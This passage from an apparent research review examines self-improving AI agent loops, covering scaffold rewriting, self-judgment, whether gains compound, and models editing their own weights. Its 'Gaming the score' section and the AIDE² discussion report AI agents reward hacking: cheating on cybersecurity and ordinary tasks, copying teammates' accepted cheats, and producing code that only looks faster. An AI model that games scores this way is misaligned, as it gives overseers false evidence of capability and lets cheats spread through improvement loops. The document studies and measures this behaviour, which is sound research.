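These results may not apply to current agents. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier and were only pretrained, whereas agents use models further trained to follow instructions and reason. When Song and colleagues repeated some of the tests on instruction-trained models, the results were noisier. The judging task also differs, because checking an answer means looking for an error in the answer itself, while judging a new scaffold means predicting how a program will affect thousands of future runs.

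### Scaffold loops without outside scores

ELITE comes closest to testing how well a model judges changes to its own scaffold. Its base model combines features of seven changed versions without seeing any task scores. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with other ways of choosing, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all of them. They averaged ELITE's scores over three runs but ran each alternative once.

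| Way of choosing | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Model combines features of seven versions (ELITE) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Model picks one of the seven | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Model compares the seven in pairs | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Loop tests the seven on 30 Pro tasks and keeps the best | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
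| Model writes one version, with nothing to choose among | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The version that used test scores from Pro to choose among candidates did best on Pro but worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. This would be expected if the loop partly overfitted to its 30 tasks. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error on 30 tasks is 7.3 points, so the best of seven equal candidates would appear about 10 points better than it is by luck.

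Even the loop that wrote one version at a time, which left the model nothing to choose between, gained almost 22 points on Pro, so most of the improvement there didn't depend on the model's judgment. That loop's scores on Verified and Polyglot didn't change, which suggests that combining several versions, as ELITE does, helped produce more generally useful changes. But ELITE also used more computation, and single runs could differ by several points by chance.

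In the round where one of ELITE's seven versions scored 3.3%, a random pick would have averaged about 70%, while the combined version scored 81.7%. Avoiding the broken version mattered far more than finding the best of the other six, since chance could explain the differences between their scores. Later judgments in that run were less reliable, and two of the five accepted updates lowered the score.

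If self-judgment improves with the model, ELITE should do better with stronger models. One comparison fits this prediction. ELITE finished 1.1 points behind the Darwin Gödel Machine on Pro with DeepSeek, and 4.4 points behind with the weaker Qwen-3.7-Plus. But the Darwin Gödel Machine selects changes using those same Pro tasks, and its Qwen result comes from a single run.

The other two benchmarks, Verified and Polyglot, give a cleaner comparison because neither guided any of the loops. Averaged over both, ELITE closed about 20% of the headroom with Qwen, 20% with DeepSeek and 24% with Claude Opus 5.5. These figures give little sign that stronger models gain much more when they choose changes themselves, though Opus started from a different scaffold and the figures reflect the whole loop rather than judgment alone.

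A better test would give the same seven programs to judges of different strengths, then compare each judge's choice with the programs' scores on several hundred tasks. Because every judge would read the same programs, the test would require the expensive runs only once. Ren and colleagues varied the selection method but not the judge's strength.

Agents that learn on the job have an even harder problem, because they may get only one attempt at each task. Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), studied this case using Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method in which an agent builds up a playbook of lessons in its prompt. Hu built two versions in which the part that writes the playbook had its own lasting memory, so that it could learn to write better lessons. One version also practiced beforehand on tasks it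 could retry.

Neither version reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld, even though AppWorld's tasks are similar enough that lessons from one have a good chance of helping with another. With a smaller model, the memory led to a much longer playbook and worse performance. This is consistent with weaker models being worse at deciding what to keep, but it is only one experiment, and small models may instead have more trouble using long prompts.

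On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use, even ordinary ACE brought no consistent improvement over agents that didn't learn. To look for reasons, Hu audited 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and only 35 also showed a well-supported fault in the agent. For the other 39, a lesson about what the agent did wrong could easily have been false. Because Hu selected tasks that agents often failed, the audit doesn't show how common such defects are across the benchmark.

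A stronger model might be better at recognizing when it didn't cause a failure. But Hu's audit used the internals of the benchmark, which an agent wouldn't normally see. Some bad choices come from missing information, and better judgment can't do much to prevent those.

### Gaming the score

An outside test can also go wrong through reward hacking, where the agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or the setup instead of doing the task. This is especially harmful in a self-improvement loop, because a rule that keeps the highest-scoring change will keep a successful cheat.

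Cheating can distort scores more than noise does. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, and all but one cheated at least once. Strict instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

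The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each variant ran five times.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
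| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Newer models from the same developer often cheat less. The rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large for chance to explain.

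How much a model cheats doesn't simply follow from its capability. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed commercial models, cheated more than any of the open-weight ones. A more capable model is better at noticing shortcuts, but whether it takes them depends largely on its training. A developer that rewards a model on tasks with flawed scoring may teach it to cheat, and Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A model can therefore make better edits than another and still be a worse choice for a loop that relies on its own scores.

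Even when a model rarely cheats, a loop that tests many candidates can still select a cheat. Suppose each candidate cheats as often as the model did in Gray Swan's scenarios, and a cheat always gets the top score. With ten candidates per round, the loop would select a cheat in about 8% of rounds at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, 34% at Claude Opus 5.5's, and almost all rounds at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Over ten rounds, even Astra's rate would give a 55% chance of selecting at least one cheat. The real risk could be much lower or higher, because editing a scaffold is different from the tasks Gray Swan tested.

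Testing changes on fresh tasks protects well against luck but not against cheating, because a shortcut that earns an undeserved high score on one set of tasks will often earn one on another. Hiding the scoring from the agent, as the self-improving system AIDE² does, gives the agent less to exploit.

The setting also affects how much a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that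 had seen an empty record.

Many self-improvement loops keep a similar record in their archives, and SICA's agent reads through its archive before each change. If the same effect occurs there, a model that rarely cheats could start to cheat after one bad version enters the archive. Deleting that version would then be safer than keeping it with a failing mark.

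## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A self-improvement loop can raise an agent's score substantially without becoming more effective at improving the agent. Suppose an agent starts at 20% and each round closes 20% of the remaining gap to 100%. Over four rounds it gains 16.0, 12.8, 10.2 and 8.2 points and ends at 67%. Now suppose each round also makes the improver 10% more effective, so that it closes 20% of the gap in the first round, 22% in the second and so on. The gains are then 16.0, 14.1, 12.1 and 10.1 points, and the agent ends at 72%.

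Only the second loop compounds, meaning that its improvements help it make further improvements. But its gains shrink too, and after four rounds it is only 5 points ahead. Whether a curve rises or flattens therefore doesn't show whether the loop compounds. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a control run with a frozen improver to separate the benefit of a better improver from that of more searching.

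### The Darwin Gödel Machine with a frozen editor

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison with a system that picks parents at random from its archive, favoring agents with high scores and few working children. If the weight were the score divided by one plus the number of working children, the system would pick an agent that scores 40% and has no such children four times as often as one that scores 50% and has four.

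The system tests each child agent on 10 tasks, discards those that can no longer edit code, and tests the rest on about 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it tests an agent on another 140 tasks if the agent passes more than 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two.

In the control run, the archive grows the same way but the original agent writes every change. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that always chooses the best agent as the parent, and one that keeps no archive and always builds on the latest working agent.

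| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset | Children that can still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Parent is always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

With the editor frozen, the loop gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement therefore required only more searching, not a better editor. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are the clearest evidence that a scaffold loop can compound.

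The paper reports only one result for each control, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while the control with a frozen editor scored 28.0%. If runs with a frozen editor vary as much as runs of the full system, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 4% of the time.

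The share of working child agents supports the same conclusion, and it measures editing more directly than a benchmark score does. Over 80 rounds, the full system produced 41 agents that could still edit code, and the control produced 26. The gain per working agent was about 0.73 points in both runs, so the improved editors may have helped mainly by breaking fewer of their child agents, rather than by making better changes. But the control's progress tapered off early, so another 15 working agents might not have brought it to 50%.

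The file-editing tool is a likely reason for the higher success rate. The original agent could only replace whole files, which is risky when a program keeps growing. The full system wrote itself a tool that replaces only selected text. Such a tool makes every later edit safer, but a loop can add it only once. If the control had started with a good file editor, its disadvantage might have been much smaller.

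The Polyglot result is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only the editor in that experiment, and the finished scaffold raised Sonnet's own score by only about a point on Polyglot and from 20.0% to 24.5% on SWE-bench. A scaffold that helped Sonnet so little as a solver seems unlikely to make it a much better editor. Either editing an agent takes skills that these benchmarks barely measure, or some of the 10-point difference is luck after all.

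A loop can also compound its mistakes. In the version without an archive, agents still rewrote themselves, but a bad edit weakened the agent that had to write the next one. Only 32.5% of the new agents worked, no better than when the editing agent never changed, and the score hardly moved. The archive let the search return to older agents and keep building on ones whose scores had temporarily dropped. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops.

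The gains themselves hold up fairly well on tasks that didn't guide the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes the 50 tasks that did, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a smaller rise than on those 50 alone. The agent evolved on SWE-bench, without any exposure to Polyglot, scored 28.9% on Polyglot. But no one has tested the control's agents on other benchmarks, so the advantage of a better improver could be smaller on new tasks.

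### Whether good agents have good descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption that high-scoring agents are also better at improving themselves, by checking how well an agent's score predicts what its descendants will achieve. They borrow the biological term clade for an agent together with all its descendants, and define an agent's clade metaproductivity as

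CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every agent a′ in the clade of a

where U is an agent's true score and the expectation covers the different ways the rest of the search could go. An agent with a mediocre score has a high CMP if the search is likely to reach a very good agent by building on it. Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the exact CMP would be enough to make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof covers a simplified setting in which only the final agent's score matters and tests are repeatable.

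No one can know the exact CMP during a search, so the system estimates it from the tests run so far. It adds up the successes and failures of every agent in a clade and uses the overall pass rate to decide which agents should produce more children.

After each search finished, the researchers correlated the best score among each agent's descendants with the measure the search had used to choose parents. The correlations below give more weight to agents with more tests.

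| System | What guides the choice | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pass rate of the whole clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.44 means that an agent's own score accounts for about 20% of the variation in its descendants' best scores, and a correlation of 0.27 means that it accounts for about 8%. An agent's score is therefore a poor guide to which agent a search should modify next.

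Two features of the calculation lower these correlations, so they don't show that better agents are poor improvers. One is noise in the scores. If agents' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and each score has a standard error of 6.5 points, the scores correlate at only 0.61 with the true rates. Even if an agent's true pass rate correlated perfectly with its descendants' success, the measured correlation would then be at most 0.61. The clade measure pools many more tests, so noise affects it less.

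Ancestry also distorts the comparison. Every other agent in the tree descends from the starting agent, so its best descendant is the best agent the search produces, however weak the starting agent is. Along any line of descent, the agents' own scores tend to rise, while the score of each agent's best descendant can only stay the same or fall. This would weaken the correlation even if each agent were better at making improvements than its parent.

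CMP also combines the quality of the code a parent passes on with the parent's skill in editing that code. A parent with well-organized code could therefore have excellent descendants without being a good editor.

The clade measure did a little better than the alternatives as a search method. Wang and colleagues ran all three systems with GPT-5 writing the changes and GPT-5-mini solving SWE-bench tasks. Each system started from the same agent, which scored 40.0%. With a limit of 800 task runs, SICA reached 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. The gaps between them are only two tasks out of 60, and SICA broke down before using half of its budget. The order was the same on Polyglot, where the systems used different models and improved from 20.3% to 25.4%, 27.1% and 30.5%.

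A longer run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which began with a stronger agent, produced a smaller gain. Over 8,000 task runs, the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. This was half as many points as the earlier run gained with a tenth as many task runs, and it closed 18% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 28%. About two thirds of the gain carried over to 207 unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

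### Seven improvements from an unchanged editor

Later loops start from more mature agents and use much stronger models. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that rewrites an agent for AI research. In the inner loop, this agent works on research problems such as training a model or designing an algorithm. It tries many versions of a program and returns the one it judges best. An outer loop then rewrites the agent's code, runs the new version on the same problems and keeps it only if its average grade beats the previous best. The grade is based on data the inner agent never sees.

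Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes and Gemini 3 Flash did the research tasks. In eight days, the outer loop produced 99 rewrites of a deliberately simple starting agent and accepted seven of them. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 earned by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the program that the next round edits. But the human-built agent wrote every change in these runs and did not itself improve, so the main run resembles Zhang and colleagues' control rather than their full system. That run shows how much a strong, fixed agent can improve another agent.

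The seven gains averaged 0.011 each. The table shows how long the loop took to find them.

| Accepted rewrite | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 2 | 6 | 28 | 39 | 47 | 63 | 85 |
| Proposals since the last one | 2 | 4 | 22 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 22 |

The first five accepted improvements took an average of 9 proposals each, and the last two took an average of 19. None of the final 14 proposals succeeded. If the accepted improvements stayed about the same size, progress per proposal roughly halved later in the run.

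The researchers take the seven successes as evidence of a sustained trend, but the count alone is weak evidence. Suppose the 100 agents' grades were independent draws from one distribution, so that no rewrite benefited from those before it. The expected number of times that a new agent would set a record is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The three runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The main run did better than this simple model predicts, particularly in its second half, but the three together did not.

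Held-out benchmarks give much stronger evidence that the agent improved. Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the best agents after 47 and 85 steps, and the human-built agent on four benchmarks not used in the run.

| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built | Gain by step 47 | Gain from 47 to 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 | 177 | 77 |
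| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 | 0.052 | −0.008 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 | 0.536 | −0.005 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat the human-built one. The size of the weather result is uncertain because it comes from a single task with three runs per agent, and the starting agent's results varied widely.

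Nearly all of these gains came in the first 47 steps. After that, the improvement was clearly larger than the noise only on ALE-Bench, where it was 0.44 times the earlier gain, or 0.54 times after adjusting for the smaller number of later proposals. On the other three benchmarks the ratio is close to zero. Part of the reason is that the starting agent had a problem the loop could fix only once. It put every earlier attempt and its output into each new prompt, so its prompts kept growing, and some runs ended because the prompt no longer fit in the context window. The final agent used short summaries instead, which cut the length of its prompts about fiftyfold by the end of runs on two of the benchmarks.

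Some changes may have had no effect. The final agent has a rule that penalizes suspiciously high scores, to avoid choosing a program that was just lucky. When the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which program the agent chose. Other changes were more substantial, including a search policy that spreads attempts over five different strategies and periodically tries a new strategy on the best program so far.

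The rewritten agents also cheated less, although the grade didn't measure cheating. The researchers asked each agent to speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code, then tested the results inside real training programs. They counted a result as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half that speedup, or crashed, in training. The reward-hacking rate fell from 55% with the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

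With only 38 cases per agent, the drop from 39% to 32% is about three cases and could easily be chance. The overall drop is more convincing. This measure also counts honest optimizations that work only in isolation, so the change may reflect more careful engineering as much as less cheating. Selecting on a hidden score did not produce the expected increase in cheating. The hidden score also blocked many misleading changes. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible score.

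### The discovered agent as editor

Srikanth and colleagues then tested directly whether the loop had produced a better improver. In what they call an ignition test, they used the agent from step 47 to write the changes in the outer loop and, in separate runs, used the human-built agent for comparison. Both agents edited copies of the step-47 agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent as editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent's average reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but with three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive. The discovered agent kept finding improvements and showed no obvious loss of ability as an editor, but there is also no sign that it was better.

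This is a demanding comparison because the rival is a commercial product. The discovered agent may well be a better editor than the simple agent the loop started from, but the researchers didn't test this. That test would be closer to Zhang and colleagues' control, in which the frozen editor is the starting agent.

The step-47 agent had outscored the human-built agent on three of the four held-out benchmarks and tied on the fourth. If skill at research tasks carried over directly to skill at improving agents, it should also have been the better editor. No advantage appeared, which fits the weak correlations in Wang and colleagues' study, though three runs could easily miss a moderate advantage.

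The final grades may also have been too close to a ceiling to reveal a difference. The original run ended at 0.778, and both sets of new runs ended within 0.004 of that. With the same solver, tasks and budget, there may have been little left to gain above 0.78. Speed would then be the better measure, and reaching the same level in half the steps would be a large advantage if the result held up. Detecting a difference of 0.01 in final grades with 80% probability would take about 16 runs of each editor, if grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01.

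### Opening more of the improver to change

These loops may compound weakly because they can rewrite only part of what makes an improver good. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can change their tools and workflow, but not how the system picks parents or what evidence the editor receives. Liu and colleagues obtained their larger gains by changing that evidence in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. People designed that change, but a loop with access to the same parts might find others like it.

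*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the system also edit the agent that writes the changes. The researchers ran the system on paper reviewing and on designing rewards for robots, then moved the evolved improver to a new domain, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. It made faster progress there and reached a higher final score than the original improver, which suggests that the system had learned something general about improving agents. In the main experiments, the method for selecting and evaluating agents stayed fixed.

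In *Skill∞* (2026), the improver is a set of written instructions for refining an agent's skills. The original instructions had let the model accept two new versions of a skill that left the same fault in place, one of which had only tied with its predecessor. The model therefore wrote a rule to check whether a tied or worse version had fixed the fault. The new instructions raised the improver's score from 0.55 to 0.83, and this one change accounted for nearly all of the gain. The next rewrite only tied that score, and the process stopped after two further candidates.

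*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) has the best numbers on how gains change over time. It compares two versions of one system over five rounds, which it calls terms. One version keeps its improver fixed, and the other updates it.

| | Gain in term 2 | Gain in term 5 | Average round-to-round ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original improver | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Updated improver | 7.2 | 1.4 | 0.58 |

Each ratio is the constant factor that would turn the first gain into the last over three steps. If these ratios held, the total gain from term 2 onward would approach 10.3 points with the original improver and 17.1 with the updated one. About 70% of that difference comes from the updated improver's larger first gain, and the rest from its higher ratio.

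The updated improver is clearly better, and at term 5 it still gains twice as much per term as the original. But both versions level off, and neither ratio is close to 1. *MetaRSI / RSI2* concludes that updating the improver leads to a later plateau and a higher ceiling.

Gains decline partly because the scores have less room to rise, a problem *Hyperagents* also notes in its own results. Still, improvement generally slows in the results that separate early gains from late ones. AIDE² made most of its held-out gains in the first half of its run, and many of the Evo-Bench editors peaked early.

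### Compounding and the strength of the base model

No study appears to have measured how the advantage of an improved improver changes across base models from weak to strong. *SelfSearch* compared frozen and improving improvers with two models, but its losses of 1.7 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek are too similar to suggest a trend. *MetaRSI / RSI2* ran its loop on six models, with each model filling every role. It ran for only two further terms per model, which gives one round-to-round ratio each, too little to distinguish a real difference in compounding from noise.

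Differences in scaffolds make it hard to tell from separate studies whether the effect shrinks as models improve. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 11 points lower when its editor was frozen. AIDE² found no advantage for its discovered editor with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7. But the frozen editor in the first study had two basic tools, while the rival editor in the second was the product of two years of engineering. That difference could explain the contrasting results even if the models had been equally strong.

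A better scaffold may help a strong model less, because the model may already edit large programs safely and read long logs well. But a stronger model may also be better at finding flaws in the improvement process itself, as in *Skill∞*, and at using the extra evidence that a better process provides.

The comparisons of editors and solvers show that a better model can make a loop's gains larger, at least when the starting scaffold is bare or the tasks are hard. They don't measure the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's.

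Researchers could test this without running any new loops. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code is public, and its first and last SWE-bench agents can run on any model. Both agents could try to improve the same third program, first with a weak model and then with a strong one. The results would show whether the evolved scaffold makes a bigger difference with the weak model or the strong one.

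## Whether newer models are better at improving models

A scaffold loop benefits from a better base model but doesn't improve that model. Gains can build up across model generations only if the loop's output changes a model and the changed model does the next round of improving.

Some researchers have built small versions of such a loop by training or editing the weights of open models. AI companies are trying something similar on a much larger scale by having current models help build the next ones. Nobody has published a controlled experiment on the larger version, but several benchmarks now measure how well frontier models do the kind of research it requires.

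### Training the solver as well as its scaffold

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an editor that could rewrite the scaffold around the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b or train the model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights. On all three tasks, the editor began by rewriting the scaffold and switched to training once the score stopped rising.

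| Task | Start | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold changes and training | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the criminal charge in a Chinese court case | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up a graphics-chip program (running time in microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Filling in missing gene-activity counts (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

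The difference is largest on the graphics-chip task. Scaffold changes made the program 1.14 times as fast as the first version, and adding training made it 14 times as fast. Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gives the model knowledge that no scaffold could supply.

The gene-activity task is a poor example of that. The improvement came with a two-line step that rounds the estimated counts to whole numbers and removes negative ones. The editor never wrote those two lines during the scaffold phase, but it easily could have. No control run used the training budget for more scaffold changes, so some of the gain may also come from extra attempts.

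The court-case result has a different weakness. During training, the model wrote classification programs, and the system rewarded each one for its accuracy on the test cases. The final accuracy of 70.1% was measured on the same cases, so accuracy on new ones could be lower.

SIA updates the weights of gpt-oss-120b, but that model never becomes the improver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes every decision, and learning to classify criminal charges would probably not make gpt-oss-120b a better editor anyway.

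### A model trained on its own teamwork

Lee, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tested a loop in which the improved model does the next round of improvement. In their method, MASS, one model, Qwen3.6-27B, is the solver, the editor and the judge.

Each cycle has two stages. In the first, the model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, specifying each copy's job, what it must report, and the order in which the copies work. The team attempts a research task, and the model compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan. In the second stage, the model runs the best plan for each task 18 times, ranks the results itself, and trains on the records of the best runs. The researchers remove the plan from the main agent's prompt in these records so that the model learns to organize the work without being told how. The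 trained model then starts the next cycle in all three roles.

The first cycle used 119 records from eight programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the models' work on three held-out tasks. The first-cycle model beat the original in 53.9% of comparisons. The second-cycle model beat the first-cycle model in 60.8% and the original in 69.9%.

The second cycle therefore seems to have gained more than the first. Win rates don't add up directly, but a common conversion, the log-odds, makes them roughly additive:

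strength difference = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the win rate. The first cycle gained 0.16 on this scale and the second 0.44, a round-to-round ratio of 2.8. Taken at face value, that is well above 1. But the first gain was so close to zero that dividing by it means little. The numbers are also inconsistent with one another. The two gains together imply that the second-cycle model should beat the original 64% of the time, not 69.9%, so errors of several points seem likely.

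The other measures show no sign of gains growing from one cycle to the next. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, the score rose from about 29% to 32% in two similar steps. The model's agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% in the first cycle and to 93% in the second. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks were less like the training tasks, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a drop small enough to be noise.

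Lee and colleagues also ran something very close to a swap test. They had the original model carry out plans written by the first-cycle model and compared the results with those from its own plans. The first-cycle model's plans won 64% of the time, so training had made it a better editor, even though it had trained only on records of solving tasks. It had also become a better solver, winning 71% of the time when both models used its plans. When each model used its own plans, the first-cycle model won 80% of the time.

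These three figures are consistent with each other. On the log-odds scale, better plans contribute 0.58 and better solving contributes 0.90, for a predicted win rate of 81%. About 40% of the trained model's advantage therefore came from better editing. However, eight of the twelve tasks in this comparison were training tasks, on which the model had already seen good teamwork, so its advantage on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

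In another experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the original model as solver and gave the other roles to GPT-5.5. A stronger judge alone helped less than a stronger judge and editor together. In this loop, the stronger editor mostly saved time. It found good plans much sooner, but the original model working alone eventually found a clearly better plan for 11 of the 12 tasks.

Much of what the model learned was how to delegate. With no plan in its prompt, the original model successfully passed work to a copy of itself in 1 of 110 runs. The first-cycle model did so in 48 and the second-cycle model in 87. Training had built part of the scaffold's function into the weights, so the next cycle can search for other improvements. But the model can learn to delegate only once, and it had mostly done so after two cycles.

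### Models that edit their own weights

Training uses a standard algorithm to calculate how each weight should change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had models make the changes themselves, without the algorithm. Each model could read its graded answers to mathematics problems, inspect its weights and internal activity, and write code that altered the weights. It could also run itself 20 times, for example to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

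The researchers tried four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. In a second task, they overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, which reduced the copy's score to zero. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy. The table shows the results when every size had the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

| Model | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
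|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4B | Scored 0% after each edit it tested, then withdrew them all | 0% to 0% |
| 9B | 47.5% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| 27B | Withdrew its edit | 0% to 33.0% |

On the first task, no model improved itself under equal conditions. The 27B model succeeded only in later sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which made each test faster and left time for more tests. One such session raised its accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. Eight more sessions added a safeguard, a test on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. The model withdrew in five and submitted an edit in three. The two best edits raised accuracy by 4.0 and 6.6 points, which is too much to be chance with eight answers to each problem.

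The smaller models had one session each on their own weights and never worked under these easier conditions, so the repair task is better evidence that size matters. The 27B model measured the largest values in each matrix, found a value 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. This recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Changing only the matrix it had identified would have recovered nearly all of it, reaching 55.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

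As with STOP, part of the harm came from poor selection. The 4B and 9B models mostly added random noise to their weights, which was unlikely to help. But the 9B model also tested its edit only on problems the original model had failed, so its tests could not show whether the edit made performance worse. A final comparison on ordinary problems would have ruled out the edit.

The successful edits fixed a narrow problem. With the shorter limit, about 80% of the 27B model's answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It often reached the right result and then repeated itself until it hit the limit. Its best edit raised a single setting by 0.5 in every layer of one type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The edit adds no computation per answer, but once a model stops reliably, fixing this problem can't produce further gains.

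Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' experiment started from the original weights, with the original model as editor, so the edits did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose each time a newly submitted edit replaced the last, but three edits of different quality would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. They leave the obvious next step, letting the edited model run a session on itself, for future work.

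The size threshold also depends on the method. *ScienceBuddy* (2026) started with Qwen3.5-4B, the same model that broke itself in Fan and colleagues' experiment, and improved it over three cycles. Each cycle had ten rounds of scaffold changes followed by 20 reinforcement learning updates. The scaffold changes raised validation accuracy from 38.9% to 44.4% in the first cycle, 34.4% to 46.7% in the second, and 61.1% to 70.0% in the third. The system also solved held-out problems it had previously failed. A 4B model may be far too weak to work out which of its own weights to change, but it can still improve if a training algorithm determines this instead.

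### Research tasks across model generations

A frontier model can contribute to its successor without editing itself, by writing training code, preparing data, running experiments or training a smaller model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly loose prompt. Post-training refers to the later stages of training that shape a model's behavior.

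The broadest test of these skills is RSI Bench, which Scale AI released on December 2, 2026. About 60 AI researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which cover ten areas, such as choosing training data, designing models and making them run faster (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). Each task gives the agent something that already works and up to 12 hours on a high-end H100 chip, or the equivalent, to improve it. A hidden test then scores the result.

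The score is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves, and it is negative if the agent makes things worse. Scale ran 13 frontier models three times on every task.

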